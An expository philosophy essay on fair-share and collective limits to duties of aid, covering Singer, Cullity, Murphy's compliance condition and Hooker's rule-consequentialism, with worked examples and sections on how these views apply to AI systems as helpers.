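# Fair-share and collective limits on how much aid an AI system owes

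## What duties of aid are and why their cost adds up

Duties of aid are moral duties to help people in need, including people the helper has never met. Philosophers disagree about how much these duties require, including whether the few who help must make up the difference when most of those who could help do nothing. This question first arose about people with money or time to spare, but it also applies to AI. If one AI system could meet needs that millions of people and other AI systems leave unmet, does it owe all of that aid or only a share?

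Beneficence is the general duty to promote the well-being of others, including strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes it from benevolence, which is a character trait, and from supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not wrong to leave undone. A few philosophers, including Bernard Gert, hold that outside special roles such as a doctor's, helping is an ideal, not an obligation. The mainstream view is that some help is obligatory, at least a rescue that carries little risk for the rescuer. Hardly anyone thinks a physician must walk unprotected into an epidemic, and the hard cases fall between these two extremes.

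### Singer's pond and principle

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gave the debate its modern form. When he wrote it, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but donors had given only about £65 million in total. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad, and adds a principle that has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak version, which Singer at first called moderate, requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

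The principle applies to someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. Pulling the child out would muddy the passer-by's clothes. Muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death, so the passer-by ought to wade in.

Even the weak version has large consequences, because neither version makes an exception for distance or for the number of people able to help. A refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child ten yards away, if relief organisations can deliver the help. Someone who is one of millions able to help has the same duty as someone who is the only one. Singer defends this second point by adding idle bystanders to the pond example and arguing that their presence does not lessen the duty to pull the child out.

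The strong version of Singer's principle requires people to give until they reach the point of marginal utility, where giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepts that this would leave them in nearly the same material circumstances as a Bengali refugee, but still thinks the strong version is correct. The weak version may require less. But the philosopher John Arthur objected that someone could sincerely count fashionable clothes as morally significant, and Singer conceded in a postscript that the weak version makes the duty too easy to avoid. In later work, Singer proposed a public standard of about 10 per cent of income, without giving up the strong version.

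Much of the later literature discusses a close relative of that principle, which the philosopher Liam Murphy called the optimising principle. Under it, each agent must keep helping until further help would harm the agent as much as it benefits others. The principle belongs to consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right act is the one with the best outcome, and it requires roughly as much aid as Singer's strong version.

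The pond case alone does not establish the full duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, an argument for that duty would need to start with a case in which the rescuer must lose both legs to save the child, and people do not agree that such a sacrifice is obligatory. It also matters how often the passer-by comes across a drowning child.

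### How small costs accumulate

Suppose a person rescues every drowning child they meet, and each rescue ruins $20 worth of clothing. If they meet one child in a lifetime, they lose $20. Although each rescue still costs $20, they lose $7,300 a year if they meet one child every day, and $73,000 a year if they meet ten a day, which is more than many people earn.

Letting people favour themselves a little does not stop the cost of aid from adding up if each act is judged separately. Suppose a helper must act only when the benefit to the other person is at least ten times the cost to the helper. If a hundred acts each meet that test, their total benefit is also at least ten times their total cost. The same is true of a million acts, so the test never gives the helper a reason to stop.

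Raising the ratio does not work well either, as Noggle (2009) shows in *Give Till It Hurts?* with an example about guitar lessons. The lessons cost $5,000, and learning to play matters a quarter as much to the would-be guitarist as eyesight does. Early treatment for trachoma, a disease that otherwise causes blindness, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money would save the sight of 2,500 people. To justify taking the lessons, the guitarist must count their own interests 10,000 times as heavily as other people's (2,500 divided by a quarter). Anyone entitled to that much self-preference could also refuse to spend $1 on a bottle of water to put out a small fire that was about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car. Noggle credits the general form of the problem to James Fishkin. A principle strong enough to require a rescue that takes little sacrifice becomes overwhelming when millions of people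 need one, but if it is weakened enough to avoid this, it will hardly ever require anybody to help.

Whether the duty accumulates in this way depends on whether a helper may count past giving. Garrett Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), as summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, contrasts two approaches. The iterative approach treats each further person in danger as though that person were the first. The aggregative approach limits the duty by what the helper has already given. The case for the iterative approach is stronger than it may look. Koltonski's *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* quotes Cullity's point that a beneficent person helps someone because that person needs help, and what the helper did for others last year has no bearing on that need. Whatever sacrifice the helper had to make for the first person, they must make again for "the thousand-and-first".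 Cullity calls the result the Extreme Demand. It requires people to keep contributing until no lives remain to be saved, or until the next contribution, taken on its own, would be too large a sacrifice. Giving up a cinema trip or a new book is never that large a sacrifice, so the Extreme Demand rules out both.

Cullity argues against the Extreme Demand from the kinds of help we owe people. If a one-line email from me would reunite two long-parted sisters, I ought to send it. But I cannot have a duty to help people get something it is wrong for them to have. So it cannot be wrong for the sisters, or for me, to enjoy friendships and projects that take time away from saving lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that a wrongly obtained pleasure may still be good for the person who has it, and that this is reason enough to help that person get it.

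Other critics challenge Singer's pond analogy. Timmerman (2015) argues that the near-universal intuition about one drowning child does not establish Singer's general principle. In Oxford University Press's summary of the argument, a fairer analogy would have the passer-by constantly pulling children out of ponds and giving up everything in life less important than a child's life. Far fewer people would call that obligatory. Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, maintain that many replies to Singer may weaken his principle without answering the comparison with the pond.

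### Too much, or too much because others do too little

The complaint so far has been that a duty of aid can take too much from the helper. A separate complaint concerns where the burden comes from, and explaining it requires a few terms. Full compliance is the imagined situation in which everyone who owes aid gives what they owe, and partial compliance is the actual situation, in which some do not. An agent's fair share is what that agent would have to contribute under full compliance. A complier does at least their fair share, and a non-complier does less. Slack is the aid that non-compliers leave undone.

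Suppose there are 1,000 people in need and 100 equally able helpers, and helping each person costs $50. Under full compliance, each helper assists ten people and pays $500. In a second case, some of the helpers do nothing and the rest follow the optimising principle.

| Helpers who comply | Slack (people left without help) | People each complier must then help | Cost to each complier |
|---|---|---|---|
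| 100 | 0 | 10 | $500 |
| 50 | 500 | 20 | $1,000 |
| 20 | 800 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | $50,000 |

If *N* people need aid, *n* helpers owe it and *k* give it, the fair share is *N*/*n* and the optimising principle requires *N*/*k* from each helper who gives. The last row assumes that the final $50 still does the recipient more good than losing it harms the helper; once that is no longer true, the helper may stop. Murphy's own principle would hold every complier to a sacrifice of $500 in all four rows.

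Either complaint can arise without the other. If the number in need rose to 100,000 and everybody complied, each helper would owe $50,000. A helper could call that excessive but could not blame anyone else for it. In the second row, $1,000 may be quite affordable, but half of it falls on the complier only because fifty other people kept their money. Murphy regards the first complaint as little more than a defence of the status quo. He thinks the real fault of utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, is that it makes unfair demands on people who comply when others do not. Noggle quotes Murphy's version of this second complaint: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

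Singer had already considered an argument of this kind in 1972. It says that if everyone in my circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and since I have no reason to give more than anyone else in my circumstances, I need give only £5. Raising the £464 million needed for the year would take about 93 million people giving £5 each. Singer answers that the argument draws an unconditional conclusion from a conditional premise. I would owe no more than £5 if everyone gave that much, but not everyone does, so by giving more I can prevent suffering that will otherwise happen.

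That seems logically right, but it does not settle the matter, because a defender of fair shares can say openly that the imagined situation determines what each person owes in the real one. Singer does take other people's conduct into account. When others can be expected to give, each person owes less because less need remains. On his account, my duty also grows when others give less, and Murphy objects to that increase.

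Murphy hesitates to call it unfair that the optimising principle makes compliers take up the slack left by non-compliers. Everyone faces the same requirement, and the non-compliers also ought to be doing more than their original share, so the principle does not single anybody out. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, responds with the example of a prisoner, Jake, who does a month of extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then demands a second month before handing them over. The warden does the same to every other prisoner, but it is still unfair to Jake because it breaks an agreement. Horton argues that making compliers take up the slack is similarly unfair, because it breaks the rule that the burdens of a common task should fall equitably on everyone who *should* contribute, whether or not they do.

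The prison story shows that treating everybody alike is not enough for fairness. But Horton's rule applies only if relieving need is a common task that divides into shares. Singer's argument contains no such task, only people in need and people able to help them. Someone who sees aid that way has no reason to think that compliers are doing other people's share of the work.

### Three features of an AI helper

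An AI helper is an AI system that can give or arrange aid, whether or not it owes any itself. It might explain a prescription to someone who can't reach a doctor, or fill in an application for food assistance. Singer, Cullity, Murphy and Horton make their arguments about human helpers. Applying those arguments to AI is a further inference, and three differences between human and AI helpers affect it.

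Each act of aid costs very little. A short answer to one person uses a little computing time and electricity, and it is hard to name anything morally significant that is sacrificed, so even Singer's weak principle would seem to apply. But small costs add up. If one helpful answer cost a cent, a million would cost $10,000 and a billion would cost $10 million. It is also unclear whose cost this is, because the optimising principle weighs the benefit to others against the cost to the agent who helps, but the money comes from the company that runs the system or from its customers.

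An AI model can also help in very many places at once, because it can run as many simultaneous copies. Cullity describes a "nightmare scenario" in which a person meets, everywhere and in practically unlimited numbers, people whose lives that person could save with little sacrifice. A widely used AI system is much closer to this situation than a human being is, if ordinary needs replace mortal danger. Cullity suggests that the person in the nightmare might save lives in the morning and have the afternoon free. This compromise has no obvious counterpart for a system that can do both at the same time.

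Finally, it is unsettled whether AI systems are moral agents. If an AI helper is only a tool through which people give aid, any duty belongs to those who build, run or use it, and their duty is easier to fulfil because each act takes few resources. If it is a duty-bearer, meaning an agent that itself owes aid, it may have a fair share of its own. Even then, the two complaints might not apply to it equally well. Koltonski traces the resistance to Singer to the thought that people need space to live their own lives, and a system with no projects of its own has no such space to lose. The complaint about having to do other people's share concerns how a burden is divided, so it does not obviously depend on having a life to protect, although it does seem to require someone for whom the extra work is a burden.

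## Liam Murphy's compliance condition

Liam Murphy turned the complaint about having to do other people's share into a requirement for every principle of beneficence, which he calls the compliance condition. His fullest statement of it is in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). The condition has two parts. First, a principle must not demand more of an agent when she can expect less compliance from others. Second, its demands on her under partial compliance must not exceed what they would be under full compliance. Murphy qualifies the second part in two ways, which DiGiovanni (2012) quotes in *Against Collective Consequentialism*. The imagined full compliance runs "from now on", and the comparison is made with "all other aspects of her situation remaining the same".

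The words "from now on" mean that Murphy takes today's needs and bank balances as they are and imagines that everyone starts complying now. He does not compare the helper's position with a history in which everyone had always complied. Many people are poor today partly because others failed to help them last year, so in that history there would be much less left to do. Mulgan's *The Demands of Consequentialism* (1994), which discusses an earlier version of Murphy's view, describes a famine that breaks out partly because rich countries did nothing to prevent it. Had everyone complied all along, there would have been no famine, so Mulgan concludes that on Murphy's view helpers owe its victims nothing. But if full compliance starts now, the famine is already under way, and each helper has a share in relieving it. This answer requires a definite starting point, and Kugelberg and Stemplowska argue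 in *Partial Compliance Theory* that any choice of moment is arbitrary.

Holding the rest of the agent's situation fixed means only other people's compliance changes in the imagined world. The agent keeps the same salary, health, skills and dependants, so someone with a good income can't shrink their share by imagining a world in which they earn less.

*The Structure of the Duty of Beneficence* (Lambeth, 2003) explains that Murphy measures demands by an agent's net position, counting both what the agent gives up and what the agent gains from other people's compliance. Suppose that under full compliance I would give up ten units of well-being but get four back because other people's contributions keep my local clinic open, for a net loss of six. If the others stop contributing and the clinic closes, a principle that still took ten units from me would leave me four units worse off than under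 full compliance. Murphy's condition therefore allows it to take only six.

### From a cooperative to a collective principle

Murphy first defended the condition in a 1993 article, "The Demands of Beneficence". The version Mulgan quotes from it applies to principles of beneficence. The book applies the condition to "agent-neutral" moral principles, which give everyone the same aim, but Murphy thinks only principles of beneficence are agent-neutral. The article also proposed a principle that meets the condition, the Cooperative Principle of Beneficence. It requires agents to do as much good as they can, but when others fail to comply, nobody has to sacrifice more than would be best if everyone complied. By 2000 Murphy was calling this the collective principle.

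Others had proposed similar limits before Murphy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described what he called collective consequentialism, on which each person should give the amount that would have the best results if everyone gave it. Theories of this kind base what an agent should do on an ideal world. Mulgan points out that Murphy uses the ideal world only to determine how much an agent should sacrifice.

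That difference can matter a lot. Suppose four people are needed to carry an injured climber down a mountain on a stretcher, and three of them go home. Under full compliance the fourth would lift one corner, but doing that alone would tip the climber onto the rocks. On Murphy's view, the ideal case sets only how much effort the fourth person owes, and they should put it towards whatever will help most, such as walking down to fetch a rescue team. In a 1997 reply to Mulgan, which Lambeth quotes, Murphy repeated that once the level of sacrifice is settled, agents should direct their help "wherever it will do the most good".

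The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had defended fair shares earlier, in his 1981 article "Who is starving whom?". DiGiovanni identifies two differences between Cohen and Murphy. The first is that Cohen wanted to divide duties fairly, whereas Murphy wants to divide the burdens of those duties fairly. The second is that Cohen defended fair shares by their effects as a public rule. He argued that if a community's moral code told generous people to cover for everybody else, many might decide that their own contribution made no difference. Murphy's condition does not depend on such effects, and would still hold if taking up the slack had no influence on how much other people gave.

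### The collective principle in three steps

DiGiovanni breaks the collective principle into three steps. The agent first imagines that everyone complies with the optimising principle from now on. The agent then works out, at least roughly, how well off they would be in that world. Finally, the agent considers only those acts that would leave them no worse off in the actual world than they would be in the imagined one. The agent must do whichever of these acts has the best results, or any other act with results at least as good.

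Let *F* be the agent's expected well-being under full compliance from now on. For each act *a* available to the agent in the actual situation, let *w*(*a*) be the agent's expected well-being and *V*(*a*) the expected good for everyone. The collective principle requires the act with the highest *V*(*a*) among those for which *w*(*a*) ≥ *F*. The agent may do more good by choosing an act for which *w*(*a*) < *F*, but has no duty to.

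An agent can owe at most the gap between *F* and the well-being of the most self-interested life they could actually lead. If that life would be worth 80 units and *F* is 70, the agent owes up to 10. A destitute person might have 10 units now and 50 if everyone else complied, because other people's aid would reach them. This person owes no sacrifice, and according to Lambeth, Murphy thinks many people are in that position.

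Nobody could carry out this calculation in daily life, and Murphy admits that his full wording of the principle is "horribly cumbersome". He intends the principle as a standard for judging people's motives and rules of thumb. Because people easily deceive themselves about how badly off they would be, they should choose rules of thumb that err towards giving too much.

The principle also never requires an agent to harm another person for the greater good if the loss would push that person below their own full-compliance level. But this only limits what the principle can require. It does not forbid anyone from harming others. Lambeth considers a destitute person who could become better off by robbing and killing. Refraining would be a sacrifice, and the principle requires no sacrifice from the destitute, so on its own it would permit the killings until the killer's well-being rose from 10 to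 50. Murphy does not believe that the collective principle could be the whole of morality, and he prefers to add a separate constraint against imposing losses that the principle does not require.

The principle is much easier to apply in a simple case, such as the earlier one with 100 equally able helpers and 1,000 people in need. Suppose now that each rescue lowers the rescuer's well-being by one unit, that none of the helpers is in need, and that the person rescued always gains more than the rescuer loses. Under full compliance each helper makes ten rescues, so *F* is ten units below each helper's starting level.

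| Agents who comply | Rescues each must make under the optimising principle | Rescues each must make under Murphy's principle | People left without help under Murphy's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 500 |
| 5 | up to 200 | 10 | 950 |

In the last row, five agents who followed the optimising principle would save everybody, giving up 200 units each. Under Murphy's principle, they save 50 people between them and have then met their obligation. In a case this simple, the proportion of people left without help always equals the proportion of agents who do not comply. Murphy would say that the remaining 950 people were the responsibility of the other 95 agents, who have acted wrongly. The five who complied are free to help more people, and it would be good if they did.

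### Why Murphy rejects the complaint of excessive demands

The cap of ten units depends on the size of the need and the number of people able to help, so it would double if an earthquake doubled the number in need. Mulgan objects that a helper's duty then varies with how many people are rich and how many are poor.

Murphy accepts that his principle can require great sacrifices. In the 1993 article he considered a rich minority in a very poor country cut off from the rest of the world. They would have to give up a great deal even if all of them complied, but he doubted that we would object to this in the way that we object to the optimising principle's demands on us. He has several reasons for thinking that requiring great sacrifices is not in itself a fault in a moral principle.

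One reason is that other moral requirements can demand just as much sacrifice. DiGiovanni reports two of Murphy's examples. An American parent of a chronically ill child, with no health insurance, may have to take the best-paid job available and spend the wages on medical bills. Someone ordered to cooperate with a murderous regime may have to flee or die. Hardly anyone concludes that the ban on helping murderers is too demanding. White (2017), in *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality*, makes the same point about threats and false accusations, which are wrong even when they might be a person's best way out of a miserable situation. If the size of the sacrifice alone counted against a duty, it would count against these prohibitions too, so anyone who raises the objection has to explain why it counts only against beneficence.

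White also asks why the objector counts the cost to the helper but not the cost to people who receive no help. White considers an answer from Brian McElwee, that helpers must impose the cost on themselves and most people can't motivate themselves to make very large sacrifices. White replies that what people are willing to do depends partly on what they already believe is right, and on their upbringing and institutions, which morality may need to criticise. White's question is awkward for Murphy too. In the hundred-agent example, his principle spares each of the five compliers 190 units but leaves 950 people unrescued, so he needs a reason to give the compliers' burden priority. That reason has to be that the burden was somebody else's, because he has given up the argument that it was too large.

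Murphy also doubts that anyone can say where a fixed limit would lie. Suppose a person has reached the limit by giving a certain amount to Oxfam and helping in occasional emergencies. A catastrophe then threatens many millions of lives unless everyone in the industrial West gives up a great deal of money for years. Murphy finds it hard to believe that the person need do nothing more. Lambeth has a good reply. The catastrophe greatly increases the good that each sacrifice does, so it can justify larger sacrifices even if morality may not push a helper below some minimum level of well-being. Murphy's example is therefore a stronger objection to a fixed limit on giving than to such a minimum.

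Even in the actual world, Murphy's cap may not be low. In the hundred-agent example the need runs out after 1,000 rescues, but real need declines gradually. Mulgan argues that if every well-off person gave 10 per cent of their income, starvation might end, but further gifts would still benefit recipients more than they harmed donors. The optimising principle would require everyone to keep giving until the benefit of a further gift equalled the harm, and that level of giving would set the cap. If Mulgan is right, the collective principle is still very demanding, and its only advantage over the optimising principle is that its demands do not grow when other people do nothing.

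### Beneficence as a shared project

Murphy applies the compliance condition to beneficence but not to duties such as the duty not to kill. If my neighbour commits a murder, I can't make up for it by refraining from murder twice as much. Murphy says of constraints like this that "we are not in it together, but each on our own." He thinks that asking for the effects of complying with a ban on killing to be fair across everyone would be like asking the four parents in two families that have never met to treat all the children fairly between them.

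With beneficence, everyone has the same aim, and one person's contribution affects how much is left for the rest to do. Murphy distinguishes two ways of understanding such an aim. Each person might have it individually and happen to share it with everyone else. In that case, other people's failure to help adds to my task in the same way a drought does. Or people might have the aim together, so that each sees their own efforts as part of a joint undertaking. They then have to ask how to divide the work, and what the others must do if some people drop out.

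The compliance condition is Murphy's answer to the second question, and it builds on his answer to the first. He holds that a division of the work is fair if it is equal except where there is a good reason for inequality, and that getting more of the shared task done is always a good reason. In an epidemic, a doctor may therefore have to do more than an accountant. Once the work is fairly divided, each member is responsible only for their own share. An agent who must also cover for non-compliers is taking on someone else's responsibility. Murphy and Horton disagree about whether requiring this is also unfair.

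If getting more done can justify giving the doctor a larger share to begin with, it is not obvious why it can't also justify giving compliers a larger share after others drop out. Murphy replies that the extra work is necessary only because the non-compliers refuse to act, and they could still change their minds. Reassigning their shares would treat them as forces of nature rather than responsible people. Lambeth objects that compliers can do the non-compliers' share and still hold them responsible for it. For example, a donor can cover a neighbour's missing contribution and keep pressing the neighbour to pay.

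It is also doubtful that beneficence has to be a joint undertaking. Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, notes that my duty to look after my ageing parents isn't collective just because I may need other people's help. And a person can give money to someone in need without joining any group. Lambeth adds that less depends on the choice between the two pictures than Murphy suggests. The members of a group could agree to treat desertion and bad weather alike, and a person who has the aim individually could still care whether the need comes from bad luck or other people's refusal to help.

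Murphy offers the idea that beneficence is a shared project as one plausible idea among several that support each other, and doesn't claim to have proved it. Much of the support comes from the intuition that I should not have to do more because you do less. Lambeth tests that intuition with a case in which Bill and Maude are the only people who can teach a village about birth control, and their visas will run out within weeks. Bill goes home to watch ice hockey. Some people will think that Maude need only finish her half, but others will think that she ought to do Bill's half too if she can, because the villagers still need it just as much. I find the second view more plausible when Bill's half would take Maude an afternoon than when it would take her a year, but a ceiling that depends only on full compliance would be the same in both cases.

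### Aid that costs the helper nothing

Murphy's cap limits how much a complier must sacrifice, not how many people they must rescue. The two limits coincide in the hundred-agent example because each rescue takes one unit of sacrifice, so a cap of ten units allows ten rescues. Suppose a complier who has already made ten rescues could save the 950 people still in danger by pressing a button, with no further sacrifice. Pressing it would leave the complier as well off as under full compliance and would do far more good than stopping, so the collective principle requires it. Even a destitute person, who owes no sacrifice, would have to press the button. For the same reason, the principle can require a rescuer to save a second drowning child after another bystander has walked away.

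Suppose the sacrifice needed for each rescue falls from one unit to a hundredth of a unit for everyone. Full compliance would then require a tenth of a unit from each agent, so the cap falls to that amount and still covers only ten rescues. Murphy's principle would not require an eleventh, although it would take almost no further sacrifice and save a life. Horton finds this highly counter-intuitive, and thinks the objection to doing more than one's share should weaken as the extra sacrifice gets smaller.

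A complier may owe more than ten rescues if non-compliance leaves easier ones available. Suppose a complier's share would have been a sacrifice of ten units, but the non-compliers have left many easy cases that each require only half a unit. The complier can now make 20 rescues with the same total sacrifice, and the collective principle requires all 20.

Murphy writes about people, so applying his cap to AI helpers extends his view. If an AI helper is a duty-bearer, the cap's effect depends on whether helping makes it worse off. Nothing can make a system without well-being worse off, so helping could never take it below its full-compliance level. It would therefore owe as much under the collective principle as under the optimising principle. If it could make all 1,000 rescues, it would have to make every one that others left undone. The same is true of a system that has well-being but loses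 none of it by helping. But if each act reduced a system's well-being even a little, its duty could end at its fair share, as a person's can.

Computing power may still be scarce, and using it to help one person can mean not helping another. The person who goes without bears that loss, so it does not count towards the system's sacrifice. The loss does matter at the third step of the collective principle, where the system has to choose the act that does the most good.

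If the AI helper is only a tool, the relevant sacrifice is made by the people who pay for it. Suppose 100 equally well-off people each run an AI helper, 1,000 people need one answer each, and each answer costs the helper's owner a cent. Under full compliance, each owner would spend ten cents. If only five owners comply, each may stop after ten cents, and 950 people get no answer. If the owners had instead paid a flat fee for unlimited answers, and further answers took them no time or trouble, Murphy's principle would require the five to let their systems answer everyone.

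## Brad Hooker's limit on the duty to aid

The philosopher Brad Hooker also thinks that someone who has given enough may stop. Murphy sets a limit so that helpers don't have to do other people's share, but Hooker sets one because a more demanding duty would take too much effort to teach. Hooker's limit would hold even if everyone did their part. He set out this view in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) and has revised it since.

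### The test of wrongness

Hooker is a rule-consequentialist. He asks which moral code would have the best results if people generally accepted it, and he holds that an act is wrong if that code forbids it, rather than judging each act by its own results.

Driver (2002), reviewing *Ideal Code, Real World*, gives Hooker's original test in full. The best code is the one with the highest expected value if the "overwhelming majority" of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures value in well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtracts the burden of getting people to internalise the code. If two or more codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

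Smith explains in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* that people who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilt or shame when they break it, and resent others who break it. They also believe these reactions are justified. They may still break the code by mistake or because they are tempted.

Giving priority to the worst off can change which code ranks higher. In an example from Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, a society contains one group of 10,000 people and another of 100,000. Under the first code, each member of the small group has 1 unit of well-being and each member of the large group has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. Under the second, they have 8 and 9, for a total of 980,000. But if the well-being of the worst-off group counts double, the second code has the higher total, 1,060,000 to 1,020,000. Hooker leaves open whether this priority is right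 and how large it should be.

The value lost in teaching a code can also change which code is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) compares a simple code worth *n* units once people accept it with a more demanding code worth *n* + 5. If 1 unit is lost in instilling the simple code and 7 in instilling the demanding one, their net values are *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. In general, the best code has the highest *B* − *I*, where *B* is the expected value of a code once people accept it and *I* is the value lost in instilling it, known as its internalisation cost.

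Hooker calculates the cost of teaching morality to new generations because adults have already learned a morality, which may be a bad one. Teaching racial equality to adults who grew up with racist rules costs more than teaching it to small children, and he doesn't want that extra cost to count against racial equality.

### Helping until the total cost is significant

A code with no duty to help strangers would be easy to teach but would leave many people in desperate need. A code that required people to care as much about every stranger as about themselves would take enormous time and effort to teach, because children start out mainly interested in their own gratification. Even if the teaching succeeded, it might leave people with no strong attachments. Hooker takes seriously an old utilitarian worry that people can care strongly about a few others or weakly about everyone, but not strongly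 about everyone.

The best code therefore lies somewhere between these extremes. Hooker thinks it requires people to help those in greater need, especially the worst off, even if their sacrifices become significant when added up over time. He assesses these sacrifices "aggregately, not iteratively", a distinction he borrows from Cullity.

Suppose a donor can help one person every week for $100. An iterative test applies to each payment separately, and $100 is never too much for a well-paid donor. An aggregative test adds up the payments, which come to $5,200 a year and $104,000 after twenty years. At some point the total becomes significant and the duty ends, even though the next payment would still be only $100.

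Hooker gives no figure for the threshold, but Driver quotes his remark that it isn't so high that people would have to forgo all other personal projects or deep relationships. It is still higher than what most people actually give. Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, accept that the threshold is vague, partly because a more precise rule would fit too few situations. The same rule applies to everyone, so a poor person may have to help another poor person, or even a rich one.

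The burden of teaching people to give more may not be enough to limit the duty to this level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom Carson argued in 1991 that rule-consequentialism is extremely demanding in the real world, and Mulgan later agreed. Parents teach a child to be generous once, but the child may then give for sixty years, and a small gift can save someone's sight. The burden of childhood lessons alone could hardly outweigh the good done by that giving. Hooker must also appeal to other burdens, such as continuing psychological strain and weaker attachments to family and friends. These are a good reason to reject complete impartiality, but they help much less in deciding whether a comfortable person should give 5 per cent of their income or 30 per cent.

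### Preventing disaster

A code without exceptions could require people to let terrible things happen. Suppose you can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a disaster only by taking someone's car without permission. Hooker thinks you may take it, because the best code includes a rule to prevent disaster even when that means breaking other rules. This exception applies only when breaking a rule would do far more good than following it, and how much more depends on which rule is at stake. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) quotes Hooker's view that it takes a far smaller disaster to justify breaking a promise than to justify seriously injuring someone.

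The disaster rule could remove the limit on aid. It is a disaster when innocent people starve, and a donor can often prevent some of this by giving to a good charity. There are far more people in need than any one donor can save, so an unlimited duty to prevent disaster would require donors to keep giving until they were poor themselves. Driver gives the example of Molly, who could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by donating her entire fortune to Oxfam.

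Hooker responds by putting the same limit on the disaster rule. People would find an unlimited version too hard to internalise, so Molly may stop helping once her sacrifices add up to a significant total. Driver grants that this fits the common view that people need not give up everything important to them. But people also think that personal projects must sometimes give way to a greater good, and Driver suspects that Hooker's rule requires too little of people. Hooker concedes that a limit can seem mean. Noggle and Woollard object that the limit would let a helper who has reached it walk past a drowning child.

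Hooker makes an exception when saving the world, or a significant proportion of humanity, requires the agent's life. He thinks the agent must then give it. This fits his general approach, because hardly anyone will ever face such a choice, so teaching people to accept this duty should disrupt their lives much less than teaching them to give without limit. The possible benefit is also immense. However, Hooker doesn't define a significant proportion. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even a very large famine might not qualify.

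Some philosophers regard this kind of vagueness as a serious problem. Leonard Kahn imagines a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. Clearly, John should lie. But if the number of victims falls by one at a time, it seems the threatened torture must at some point stop counting as a disaster. Kahn thinks the best code fixes that point exactly. Woollard argues that the code probably leaves it vague, because people would struggle to internalise a rule that drew a great moral distinction between cases differing by a single victim.

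### How Hooker and Murphy disagree

Hooker and Fletcher say explicitly that neither the aid rule nor the disaster rule limits what people owe to what they would owe if everyone did their share. When others are equally able but unwilling to help, the rule with the highest expected value still requires willing people to help, at least until their total sacrifice becomes significant.

The earlier example of 100 equally able helpers shows how much this matters. Each rescue costs $50 and always does more good than harm. Suppose that none of the helpers has given before and that a helper's total sacrifice becomes significant at $5,000. Hooker himself gives no such figure.

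| People in need | Helpers who comply | Cost to each complier: Murphy | Cost to each complier: Hooker | Left without help: Murphy | Left without help: Hooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $500 | $500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | $500 | $1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | $500 | $5,000 | 950 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 0 | 90,000 |

Hooker asks more than Murphy when most people who could help do nothing. When the need is vast and everybody complies, he asks much less than Murphy, because he thinks a code that demanded ten times as much would be too burdensome to instil in people everywhere.

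Other people's conduct does affect Hooker's rules in one way. To discourage free-riding, the best code doesn't require you to show kindness or self-restraint towards people who refuse to show you the same. This makes little difference to most duties of aid. A refugee who needs food has not refused to help anyone, so other donors' stinginess is no reason to give the refugee less.

Murphy could reply that this leaves out the unfairness to the donor. Hooker can't dismiss the reply as irrelevant, because his main argument for rule-consequentialism is that it fits our confident moral convictions better than rival theories and provides an impartial justification for them. Someone who is confident that nobody should have to do another person's share has reason to doubt the theory. But many people are also confident that a willing rescuer should not stop at a fair share while others drown, and that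 conviction supports Hooker.

### Codes for a world that does not exist

Hooker judges a moral code by what would happen if most people accepted it, even though most people don't. According to the ideal-world objection, a code chosen this way can give bad guidance in the actual world. *Ideal Code, Real World* contains a case that critics use to illustrate this. Ten people fall from a ship, and each of ten people on deck could easily throw a lifejacket. If everyone on deck threw one, everyone in the water would survive, so the best code might seem to require only one throw from each. But if nine of the people on deck do nothing, the tenth satisfies this code by throwing one lifejacket, and nine people drown.

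Part of Hooker's answer is to test codes at less than full acceptance. If everyone had deeply internalised the rules against violence and theft, rules about punishment would be of little use. They would still take effort to teach, so the best code for such a world would leave them out. Hooker therefore interprets "overwhelming majority" as about 90 per cent of people, including 90 per cent of each social and economic group in each society. He thinks this is close enough to 100 per cent to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone, while leaving enough people who reject the rules that the code must say how to deal with them.

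Moving to 90 per cent does not by itself solve the problem for aid. If 90 of the 100 helpers in the earlier example complied, each would have to rescue about 11 people and pay about $556. A code designed only for that situation could set its limit just slightly above Murphy's. But the unwilling 10 per cent may not be evenly spread, so nine of the ten people on a particular deck might refuse to help even if 90 per cent of humanity were willing. A rule that requires people to keep helping until their total sacrifice is significant works both on that ship and on a more cooperative one. Under this rule, the tenth passenger must keep throwing lifejackets, since throwing them takes almost no effort.

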